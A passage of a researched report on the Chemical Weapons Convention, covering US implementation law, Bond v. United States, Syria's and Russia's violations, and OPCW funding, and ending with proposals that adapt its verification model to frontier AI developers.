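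Opponents suspected a different commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* linked the association's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber told the senators the charge was shameful, and William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, said the treaty would not require the United States to loosen them. The suspicion had some basis, though. The Office of Technology Assessment had written in 1993 that the treaty might eventually ease trade with members then under strict controls, and that this gave the industry a strong incentive to support it.

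In Remillard's *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), an executive of the association says that every senator he visited was surprised that the chemical industry supported the treaty.

### The opponents' case

Critics argued that the association spoke for large companies and that small ones would bear the burden. Helms pointed out that it had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He quoted the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who thought that big firms cope well with regulation and even benefit from it, because it keeps smaller rivals out. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) also used the figure of 8,000 and maintained that most of these companies knew nothing about the obligations they would face.

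The government estimated that the treaty would cover about 2,000 plant sites. More than 90% of them made only unscheduled organic chemicals, and Reinsch showed the committee a three-page form for these sites that required little beyond names, addresses and a production range. Around 140 firms with scheduled chemicals faced more work, but most were large. Some of the alarm came from companies that the treaty would barely affect. One witness against it owned a pipe manufacturer, and Senator Joseph Biden told the committee that the company would never receive a routine inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the National Federation of Independent Business, whose members are small firms, said that it did not oppose the treaty and no longer expected it to affect its members.

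The argument about trade secrets was stronger. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant. Analysts used samples taken outside the building to learn what the propellant contained and much about how the plant made it, all of which was classified. Residues stayed in the analytical equipment even after cleaning, so a company that wanted to protect its secrets would have to buy and keep the exposed parts, at about $15,000 per inspection. An inspector could also collect air samples with a device disguised as a ballpoint pen.

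Reinsch answered that officials would agree with each company beforehand on what inspectors could see. But such an agreement would not have prevented the sampling outside the propellant plant. A better answer, from the Office of Technology Assessment's study, is that spies have many other ways to steal industrial secrets, so treaty inspections might add only slightly to the danger. Bailey was mainly concerned about challenge inspections, which could reach a biotechnology company or a weapons laboratory that would never receive a routine visit.

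The last objection was constitutional, based on the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans, including companies, against unreasonable searches. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause, meaning evidence that makes a crime reasonably likely, but a routine inspection involves no suspicion. A challenge inspection does involve an accusation, though Bailey noted that the accusing state need not supply evidence that would satisfy an American judge.

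In response to this objection, Clinton announced shortly before the vote that he had agreed with senators to require a warrant for any involuntary search of an American business under the treaty. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, as reported in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). That was seven more than the required two-thirds majority. The United States ratified the treaty the next day, four days before it took effect.

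### Who reports, and to which department

Ratification created no duties for companies. Congress imposed them eighteen months later, on 21 October 1998, through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The Act covers anyone located in the United States who makes, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical subject to the treaty, or proposes to do so. Regulations set the quantities and forms, and may demand only the minimum that the OPCW needs.

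The Act also bars those regulations from requiring reports or routine inspections for mixtures that contain less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. The States Parties later adopted a much lower threshold of 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals, so a solution containing 50% of one would count under the international guideline but not under the Act as Congress passed it.

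The State Department is the National Authority, but companies deal mainly with the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), proposed that July, firms send their declarations to Commerce. It checks them, adds up the national totals and passes the results to the State Department, which sends them to The Hague. Commerce also escorts inspectors at commercial sites and applies for any warrants. The rules do not cover the Defense and Energy Departments' military and nuclear weapons facilities.

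Under this arrangement, companies deal with Commerce, which already handles their export licences and the confidential data in them, while diplomats deal with other governments. Traders that import or export scheduled chemicals but don't make or use declarable amounts also report to Commerce, so that the national totals include their trade.

Congress also required an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation to join every inspection, presumably to watch for espionage. It barred employees of the federal agencies for environmental protection and workplace safety from accompanying the inspectors. Without that ban, companies could have feared that an arms control inspection would lead to fines for environmental or safety violations.

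### Consent, warrants and penalties

Before any inspection, the government must ask for the site owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government must go to a judge. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant, which regulators use for checks that do not depend on suspicion. Officials must swear that the treaty is in force, that the site has to report and is open to routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. They must also state the purpose, the areas to search and the start and end times. If the sworn statement includes all this, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. A company can therefore insist on a warrant but has little chance of stopping a proper inspection.

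For a challenge inspection, by contrast, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause if the owner refuses access, and it must give the judge any suitable evidence from the accusing state. The judge could deny the warrant if that evidence is thin. The treaty's Verification Annex partly allows for this by letting a government take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access. But the government would still have to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, as Tanzman and Kellman note. It might have to do so without showing inspectors the building that had caused the suspicion.

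Wilfully blocking a legally authorised inspection carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a separate violation. Failing to keep records or submit reports costs up to $5,000 per violation. Anyone who knowingly commits either offence can also go to prison for up to a year. These sums are small for a large chemical company, so the threat of prison and bad publicity probably matters more.

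The penalties for chemical weapons themselves are far heavier. Section 229, which the Act added to the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to make, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. A court can sentence an offender to any number of years in prison, and if someone dies, the punishment is life imprisonment or death.

### Compensation for a leaked secret

The OPCW is not liable for leaks, so American industry wanted someone else to be, and Congress made the U.S. government liable. A company that loses confidential information through an inspector can sue the government, which may not claim immunity. The company must first produce enough evidence to support its claim, and the government must then disprove it. This helps a company that can show a suspicious loss but cannot trace every step of the leak.

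A company that seeks compensation for the loss of property has to give a year's notice, during which the government tries to settle the matter by diplomacy and other means. If the government has to pay, it tries to recover the money from those responsible. The Act imposes sanctions of at least ten years on an inspector whose leak made the United States liable and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged it. The sanctions include blocking their American assets and barring loans from American banks. A foreign government that encouraged a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, though the President can waive them. Inspectors who wilfully leak information are barred from the United States, along with their spouses and young children.

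The Act exempts confidential business information from public requests for government records. An official who deliberately discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. The industry had asked for this kind of protection and for government compensation, and it got much of what it wanted in return for its support.

### The right to refuse and the rule on samples

Two clauses went further than industry needed. One allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The other forbids sending samples from American inspections to laboratories abroad. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that a Judiciary Committee added both. Supporters of the treaty hoped to soften them in talks between the two chambers, but Congress put the bill unamended into a large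 spending law and those talks never took place.

The President's power to refuse an inspection is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Members agreed to accept challenge inspections anywhere on their territory, and they gave the Executive Council 12 hours to stop an abusive request. Managed access already protects military secrets while still requiring the government to address the suspicion, whereas a refusal would prevent the inspection altogether. The clause requires the President to act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, and a president who never used the power would not break the treaty. But even if the power is never used, other governments can see that the United States claims a right that the treaty does not give it.

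How much the sample rule conflicts with the treaty depends on the type of site. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the treaty requires the government's consent for outside analysis, so the United States may refuse it. At other sites, and in challenge inspections, inspectors may need outside analysis when their own results are inconclusive. Analysis at an American laboratory would satisfy the Act, but other states might not trust a test done in the country under suspicion. The rule does reduce one risk that Bailey described, that a foreign laboratory could learn far more from a sample than whether it contained a scheduled chemical.

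According to the Congressional Research Service, critics called these provisions "treaty-breaking" and warned that they might give other countries an excuse to adopt similar ones. The OPCW's totals do not show whether that happened. They count the states with laws on access for inspectors, but not how many kept a right to refuse access or banned the export of samples.

### Three years behind the treaty

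Under the treaty's 30-day rule, the first American declarations were due at the end of May 1997. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies to supply the figures until October 1998. The President then had to divide the work among departments by executive order.

Commerce issued rules on exports in May 1999 and proposed the main regulations on 21 July, more than two years after the deadline. It gave the public until 20 August to comment and planned to give companies 90 days from the final rule to submit their first declarations. Firms with Schedule 2 chemicals had to report their activities as far back as 1994, so some needed records from years before any American rule required them. Commerce issued the final rule at the end of December 1999. The first industry declarations and inspections followed in the spring of 2000, about three years after ratification.

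By mid-June 1999, OPCW teams had carried out about 120 inspections at commercial plants, none of them in the United States. Governments with large chemical industries complained that their companies bore a burden that American competitors escaped. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1993 that the system would have to look fair, and the country with the largest share of the industry was now missing from it. The American delay also made it harder to compare trade figures, because American companies did not yet have to report their side of shipments.

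The three-year delay did less practical damage than its length suggests, because the treaty did not plan to inspect OCPFs until its fourth year. The delay mainly spared plants with scheduled chemicals from inspection. But those plants were of greatest concern, and the government responsible for the delay had helped lead the negotiations.

### Bond v. United States

The Act's broadest legal test came from a private dispute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought potassium dichromate online, and repeatedly spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor thumb burn.

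Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison. Neither chemical was on the treaty's schedules, but the Act follows the treaty in defining a chemical weapon by its purpose, and Bond had used toxic chemicals to hurt someone. The Justice Department argued that this was plainly not a "peaceful purpose" and that the text of the law allowed no exception.

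In June 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn the conviction, for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that section 229 did not reach Bond's crime. American states normally prosecute local assaults, and the Court will not assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless Congress clearly says so. Roberts found no such clear statement in a law to carry out a treaty on chemical warfare and terrorism, and he thought an ordinary speaker would not call what Bond did the use of a chemical weapon. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the words of the Act obviously covered what she did. He thought the Court should have held the Act unconstitutional as applied to her.

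Bond had also asked the Court to limit *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision that lets Congress pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power. The majority did not need to decide this, so *Holland* still stands. Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas would have held that a treaty cannot give Congress powers that the Constitution does not. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the treaty power did not extend to a crime like Bond's.

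The ruling did not affect the Act's reporting and inspection rules. These would probably survive even if a later Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*, because Congress can regulate commercial production and foreign trade without relying on a treaty. The criminal ban is more vulnerable because it also covers private, noncommercial acts. Section 229 still applies to a terrorist who makes sarin, but federal prosecutors can no longer assume that it covers every deliberate poisoning. A case like Bond's is left to Pennsylvania's ordinary criminal law. If Congress wants a future treaty to govern local conduct by individuals, it will have to say so clearly, and the Court may then have to answer the constitutional question that the majority avoided.

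## What the system has caught and what it has missed

The declarations and inspections are meant to deter diversion from declared plants, expose secret weapons programmes, and make governments keep the ban. No large diversion from an inspected commercial plant is known. But Syria concealed bombs and a production site through eleven years of membership, and Britain blames Russia, another member, for two nerve agent attacks and a fatal poisoning with a toxin.

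### Diversion from declared plants

How reassuring the clean industrial record is depends on the chance that inspectors would have noticed a diversion. Suppose that ten OCPFs each diverted chemicals for a year, and that inspectors had an even chance of noticing at any plant they visited. The even chance is a guess, but the rate of visits is not: in 2024 the OPCW inspected about 3.1% of the OCPFs open to inspection. The probability that all ten plants would have escaped is:

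(1 − 0.031 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

A year without a discovery is therefore almost as likely when ten plants are violating the Convention as when none are. For Schedule 2 sites, 18.3% of which were inspected in 2024, the same calculation gives a 0.38 probability of no discovery. If the ten OCPFs had continued their violations for five years, the probability that inspectors caught none of them would fall to about 0.46.

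So the record is fair evidence against repeated, long-running diversion from Schedule 2 plants, weak evidence about a short diversion from an OCPF, and no evidence about undeclared plants.

An employee, a customs officer or a foreign intelligence service could expose a diversion even if inspectors missed it, and news of a very large one would probably have leaked in almost thirty years. But the OPCW does not publish what it finds at named sites, so a small case could have ended without the public hearing of it.

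Even if nobody has ever diverted chemicals to weapons, inspections may not be the reason, since most chemical companies have no wish to make weapons. Evidence that inspections deterred anyone would have to come from a person who considered a diversion and gave up for fear of inspectors, and that person would have strong reason not to admit it.

The known users of chemical weapons in the Syrian war did not need an inspected commercial plant. The government had its own research centre and production sites, and the Islamic State group used sulphur mustard while it held territory that no National Authority could reach. The checks on industry may have closed off an easier route, or perhaps neither user would have used a declared plant anyway.

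The schedules do not include chlorine, the chemical weapon identified most often in Syria. According to the OPCW, chlorine was involved in 14 of the 20 incidents of likely or confirmed use that its fact-finding mission found there.

### Ten years of questions to Syria

Syria joined the Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus, brought a threat of American air strikes. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. An international operation removed these chemicals, so Syria could no longer use them, though it may have kept others. In January 2016 the Technical Secretariat verified that everything Syria had declared was gone.

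The Secretariat soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. In April 2014 the Director-General set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which held 27 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials over the next decade. The team interviewed people from the weapons programme, visited sites, took samples and studied documents. It raised each gap with the Syrian National Authority as an "outstanding issue" and kept it open until the Secretariat had enough information to close it. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and closed seven.

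Under questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more chemical agents, and a substantial quantity of munitions. But the declaration remained incomplete, because the government chose what to admit and the team could not make it admit more.

In Syria, chemical analysis could reveal that something was wrong, but inspectors needed Syrian records and witnesses to learn what it was. In November 2018 they found a Schedule 2 chemical at the Barzah site of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state institute. It belonged to a group of phosphorus compounds that includes precursors of nerve agents. Six years later, after much correspondence, the Secretariat still had no explanation that would let it close the matter. Inspectors also saw a dual-use chemical in 2022,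 and when they raised it again in November 2024, the National Authority told them nothing new.

Access was also incomplete. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections of the centre twice a year, but the Secretariat completed only 11 of the about 16 rounds due by the end of 2024.

The OPCW had more success in proving that someone had used chemical weapons. The table shows the main bodies that worked on Syria. The last row includes a figure from Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

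| Body | Started | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014 | Check whether Syria's declaration was complete | 20 amendments; 19 of 26 issues still open at the end of 2024 |
| Fact-finding mission | 2014 | Establish whether anyone used chemical weapons | 20 incidents of likely or confirmed use, from reports on 76 allegations |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, with the United Nations | 2015 | Name those responsible | Four incidents attributed to the government and two to Islamic State, before its mandate lapsed in 2017 |
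| Investigation and Identification Team | 2019 | Name those responsible in other cases | Perpetrators named in seven cases by January 2026 |

The last team reached its early findings even though the Syrian government refused to meet it or let it visit the relevant places. An attack leaves victims, witnesses and contaminated soil, and some of that evidence reaches outsiders, but a hidden store of bombs may leave them nothing to examine.

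The findings had mild consequences. In April 2021 the Conference took away some of Syria's rights, including its vote, which the OPCW had never done to a member before. Syria still did not make an honest declaration. When President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, it had not completed any of the declaration measures that the Council had demanded in July 2020.

### What came to light after December 2024

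The new government let the inspectors in. They had information about more than 100 sites, in addition to the 26 declared ones, that might have been involved in the programme. By January 2026 they had visited 23 sites in eight deployments and found at least two that Syria might have to declare, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

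The largest find came in May 2026. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors located dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. According to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026), Syria's mission to the OPCW reported 54 bombs like those dropped on the town of Lataminah in 2017 and 25 ground-launched munitions like those fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013. The mission also reported ingredients for sarin, equipment for mixing and storing chemicals, and the arrest of 18 suspects, including senior officers and former experts from the research centre.

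In June Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions, as its foreign minister explains in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July. In August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first munitions Syria had destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. According to Defence24, the bombs were empty, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no nerve agent.

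In September the 19 old issues were still open, and the OPCW did not yet accept Syria's declaration as complete. The search was still going on in November. An OPCW team had just identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Mines, damaged buildings and missing records slow the work.

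Some caution is sensible, because the new government supplied the detailed counts and gains from exposing the old one. UN News' *Syria* reports that Russia, in the Security Council, questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". But OPCW inspectors saw the munitions, and the find is consistent with doubts they had put in writing for years.

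Long before it could prove how much was missing, the OPCW repeatedly and correctly told its members that Syria's declaration was not accurate or complete. It had no way to look inside the right buildings until Assad lost the war.

### Russia's nerve agents

Russia reports a complete set of national laws, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of the arsenal Russia declared. In November 2026, Britain nevertheless called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain blames Russian operatives for the 2018 Novichok attack in England, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. It also says that Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020 and was "highly likely" to have killed him in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found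 in frogs. Russia denies these accusations.

In 2018, the Convention's schedules did not list the Novichok agents, although Soviet chemists had developed them decades earlier and one of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had published structures for them in 2008. Governments may have hesitated to list them because anyone can read the schedules to learn which chemicals to study. The general ban still covered the agents, but a laboratory making them had no Schedule 1 production to declare, and inspectors would probably not have tested for them.

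The States Parties changed the schedules for the first time in November 2019, when they adopted two sets of additions, one proposed by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, and the other by Russia. Laboratories working for the OPCW later found that the agent in Navalny's samples from 2020, taken less than a year after the change, resembled two of the new entries but was not on any schedule.

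Industrial inspections are even less useful against the battlefield use of riot control agents such as tear gas, which Britain accuses Russia of in Ukraine. The Convention allows police to use these agents but bans their use as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 States Parties had declared that they held them, so possession does not prove a violation. After an incident near the village of Illinka in September 2024, two laboratories found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. Ukraine had supplied the samples and the OPCW's task was a technical evaluation, so the result identified the chemical but not who had used it. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own report blaming Russia. Britain wants the OPCW to make an independent finding.

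Other governments have punished Russia mainly by voting against it. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when it received 65 votes and needed 66. It tried again each year and did worse, getting 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland got 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Losing the seat is a humiliation for a country with a large chemical industry. But Russia still votes in the Conference, and Britain says the attacks in Ukraine continue.

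### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The Convention provides for challenge inspections in cases like these. The accused state has no right to refuse one. Only the Executive Council can stop it, which requires votes from three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31. Yet by October 2025 nobody had requested a challenge inspection, and the Secretariat had used the procedure only in exercises.

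Governments seldom explain why they did not request a challenge inspection, so the reasons have to be inferred from the rules and from what states did instead. The biggest obstacle is probably the risk of finding nothing. A request has to name a place, and the accuser must be right about it. Under Part X of the Verification Annex, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing to get inside the perimeter, and managed access can then limit what they see. They can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, but a few dozen bombs are easy to move before inspectors arrive. If they found nothing at one building, the accused government could also claim that it was innocent everywhere.

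Syria suggests how hard it is to find a hidden cache through inspections. Inspectors had a long list of suspected sites, a cooperative host and, from November 2025, a continuous presence in the country, but they did not find the main cache until May 2026. A foreign government picking one site for inspection in 2016 would have needed excellent intelligence to pick the right one.

It would also have had to reveal some of that intelligence, because a request must describe the suspected breach and the information behind it. The accused state might then be able to identify the source. It could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of a defence laboratory that the accuser would rather not open. The United States has a further difficulty because it claims, in its own law, a presidential right to refuse inspections that it would be asking another country to accept.

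States also had less risky options. Britain invited the OPCW to examine evidence on its territory after the 2018 attack, and Ukraine did the same in 2024. For Syria, the Council and the Conference created special teams. These options have produced valuable findings, but none gives inspectors the right to enter a suspected weapons site in a country that wants to keep them out.

The longer governments go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more serious an accusation the first request becomes, and the harder it is to make. A government with a secret stockpile now has some reason to think that nobody will ask to inspect it.

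### Two theories of why states comply

The third aim is to make states keep the rule. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by the American international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that most governments intend to keep the treaties they join. When they fail, the usual causes are vague wording, too little time, or a lack of money, staff and expertise. On this view, reporting, discussion and technical help work better than sanctions, which are costly and seldom used.

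Harold Koh, another American international lawyer, reviewed their book in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) and thought it did not explain how a country comes to adopt a rule as its own. He argued that governments and private groups first debate a rule in some forum and produce an interpretation, which then enters domestic law and the habits of officials. After this has happened enough times, officials follow the rule because it is part of their job, and breaking it would bring them into conflict with their own courts and colleagues.

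Much of the everyday record fits Chayes and Chayes's theory. Small states without a complete law, ministries that file late, and companies that report the wrong production range mostly seem to lack capacity. If the theory is right, assistance should fix these failures, but the evidence for that is weaker. After more than twenty years of model laws, workshops and visits, 63 members still lacked the full set of basic laws in 2025. Some of them are rich, which suggests that they lack political interest, and that is harder to fix with assistance.

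Syria comes close to a natural experiment on Chayes and Chayes's theory. From 2014 to 2024 the OPCW used the methods they recommend. It asked questions, held meetings and gave the government repeated chances to correct its declaration. The government used the process to mislead the OPCW. After Assad fell in December 2024, the treaty and the OPCW's team stayed the same, but the new rulers wanted to find the weapons and lacked the means, so help became useful. Germany discussed training for Syrian specialists, and by November 2026 Britain had given £3.85 million to the OPCW's fund for Syria and made another £7 million available for destruction led by Syria. Lack of capacity explains much of the delay since Assad fell, but not the earlier concealment.

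This does not refute Chayes and Chayes, who were writing about most breaches. A weapons treaty can survive many late forms, but their theory may miss the few breaches that matter most, such as a single hidden arsenal that can kill hundreds of people.

Koh's theory fits countries such as Britain, where a statute and a permanent office have made compliance with the Convention a yearly routine. The American case is more mixed. Congress made the ban part of criminal law, as Koh would expect, but it also wrote the government's reservations into law by giving the president the right to refuse an inspection.

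Koh's account is also hard to test, because most governments with well-established routines don't want chemical weapons. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar objection to Chayes and Chayes in 1996, arguing that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little beyond what states would have done anyway. A convincing test needs a case in which a government wants to cheat and its own officials or courts obstruct it. No officials in Syria or Russia are known to have stopped their government.

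### When the government is the violator

A National Authority can hold companies to the norm because the state backs it. It has almost no power over its country's president or security service, because its budget and its staff's careers depend on the government and its legal powers usually don't cover military secrets.

The Secretariat sent its questions through the Syrian National Authority, which could give only the answers the government allowed. The Authority's officials may have lied, and some may also have known little, since a security agency supervised the weapons programme. From The Hague, it is hard to tell whether an official is withholding an answer or doesn't know it.

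Russia's case suggests that a norm may take hold in one part of a state but not in another. An office that handles industry could file accurate declarations every year while an intelligence service uses a nerve agent abroad. The plants would be complying with the convention, but their declarations would also make the country look more law-abiding than it is.

A national authority might still be useful later, because officials who keep records and know the treaty can help a new government tell the truth. Syria's new rulers have handed over more than 100,000 documents, though these come from the old chemical weapons programme generally, not specifically from the authority. Syrian prosecutors now hold 18 suspects, who face a special court. If those trials go ahead, domestic law will have begun to enforce the ban against Syrian officials, as Koh's theory predicts, but only after an armed overthrow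 made it possible.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the industrial checks can answer that Syria and Russia are the wrong test, because a 24-hour visit to a solvent factory, on five days' notice, was not designed to catch a determined state. The checks were meant to give neighbours some confidence about one another's industries, and to make each government pass laws, find its plants and learn what they produce. In November 2026, Britain similarly described verification as a way of "building confidence between States Parties".

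The reply is largely right about the design. The drafters meant challenge inspections for suspected cheating and routine inspections for everything else, so it would be unfair to blame routine inspections for missing an army's chemical weapons. The system also has real domestic benefits, because a country that has learned who makes and sells dangerous chemicals is better placed to stop a terrorist, even if it never uncovers a foreign weapons programme.

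But the routine checks were supposed to do more than build confidence. Part IX of the Verification Annex says OCPF inspections should aim in particular to verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and especially that nobody is making one. A clean report also offers little reassurance if inspectors were very unlikely to notice illegal production. Supporters who say the routine checks were never meant to catch a state leave that job to challenge inspections, which no state has been willing to use. Their defence is therefore stronger for the industrial checks than for the Convention as a whole.

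### Money, staff and lists before the 2028 review

Money was the most urgent problem when the Conference met in The Hague on 23 November 2026. The OPCW was missing about a quarter of its €83 million yearly budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October, according to the weapons expert Gregory Koblentz (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The unpaid €13.6 million made up about two-thirds of the shortfall of roughly €20 million.

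The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve. Sabrina Dallafior, the Director-General, told every division to pause operational work from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). She warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January if the arrears did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The December pause included missions to Syria, although foreign donations pay for part of them. The money could run out just as inspectors had gained the access they had sought for a decade.

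Members have little leverage over a large contributor that doesn't pay. A state loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two full years, so the American shortfall for 2026 would not be enough alone. Russia has withheld money for a different reason. Its foreign ministry says it will not pay for the team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria, because it considers the team illegitimate (Sputnik, *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team*, 2023). A government can thus try to stop funding only the part of the OPCW it dislikes. Neither shortfall fits the idea that states break their obligations because they lack capacity.

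At the same time, the Executive Council unanimously backed a revised 2027 budget that would bring industry inspections back up from 200 to 241 a year, and the Conference had the changes on its agenda. Even if the budget is approved, the added inspections will depend on members paying their contributions.

The second problem is keeping experienced people. The OPCW is a "non-career" organisation, and its rules limit most staff to seven years of service, with some exceptions. The limit brings in new people from many countries, stops anyone from holding a post for decades, and sends trained experts back to national governments. But the organisation also loses their knowledge. The Syrian case has lasted more than twelve years, so no expert under the normal limit could have worked on it from beginning to end. The Executive Council keeps returning to the policy, and had its implementation on the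 agenda in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Longer terms for a few specialists in weapons programmes and chemical analysis would preserve most of the benefits of turnover, though they would not help without money to pay the specialists.

The third problem is the lists, and it is the one the Sixth Review Conference in 2028 is best placed to take up. Epibatidine, the toxin that Britain thinks killed Navalny, is not on any schedule. The Council has supported stronger OPCW capacity for analysing toxins from living things, which would help to identify such a poison after an attack but would not oblige anyone to declare it beforehand. States Parties have also been discussing very potent drug ingredients and "bio-mediated" processes, in which cells or enzymes make the chemical. The OCPF rules cover production "by synthesis", which leaves room to argue about whether fermentation counts.

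Adding every dangerous molecule to Schedule 1 would not be a good solution, because a longer list would burden medical research and chemists can alter a molecule slightly to escape a narrow entry. Listing whole families of chemicals closes more gaps but covers more harmless compounds. Governments also have to write each change into national law, and many are still behind on the 2019 changes. It might help more to select plants for inspection by what they can do, including the small multipurpose plants that now fall below the thresholds. Britain wants "substantial reform" of verification in 2028 and says that a return to 241 inspections is not enough, but it does not specify in its statement which rules it would change.

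Politics will limit any reform. Technical changes to the schedules can go through a short procedure, but if a single State Party objects within 90 days, the Conference must decide by consensus or a two-thirds majority. A Chinese diplomat complained in 2025 that members now turn to voting too readily, according to China Daily (2025). Reformers may also lack the votes. In the November 2026 election for two contested seats, 46 states voted for Russia. If every participating state used both its votes, about 137 took part, so Russia's supporters were just over a third. States may back a candidate for many reasons, and these 46 would not all oppose a new list, but if they did and turnout were the same, the reform would fail by one vote.

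## What a frontier AI developer would declare, and to whom

No treaty requires a company to declare an AI model. But since 2024, several research groups have looked to the Chemical Weapons Convention for ways to monitor frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Like the chemical companies that file declarations under it, most of these developers are private firms with trade secrets, and most of what they make has peaceful uses.

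Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a large body of data. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. A model's training compute is the total number of single arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it.

### Four proposals that draw on the Convention

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the OPCW with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the OPCW and the IAEA. The biological treaty has no such powers, and the Soviet Union broke it in secret until defectors exposed the programme. They also observed that these bodies tend to give extra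 weight to the countries with the most advanced industries, as the OPCW's Executive Council does with its reserved seats. They drew lessons for an AI agreement but did not propose a design for one.

A full draft treaty came a year later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Convention's. They also cite the American chemical weapons act of 1998 as precedent for making private firms carry out a treaty, though they caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt such a rule,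 not that it will work. Their draft gives governments 120 days to register their large groups of AI chips, which looks optimistic given that the American chemical industry's first declarations came about three years late.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that governments could press to stop dangerous training. This would rely on a global registry of chips, declarations of data centres, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and challenge inspections. The paper compares computing power to precursor chemicals, because controlling an ingredient may be easier than controlling the finished product. Its confidence in the chemical weapons model is partly misplaced. It says that the OPCW's checks make it hard for a state to hide a weapons programme, but Syria hid part of its programme for eleven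 years.

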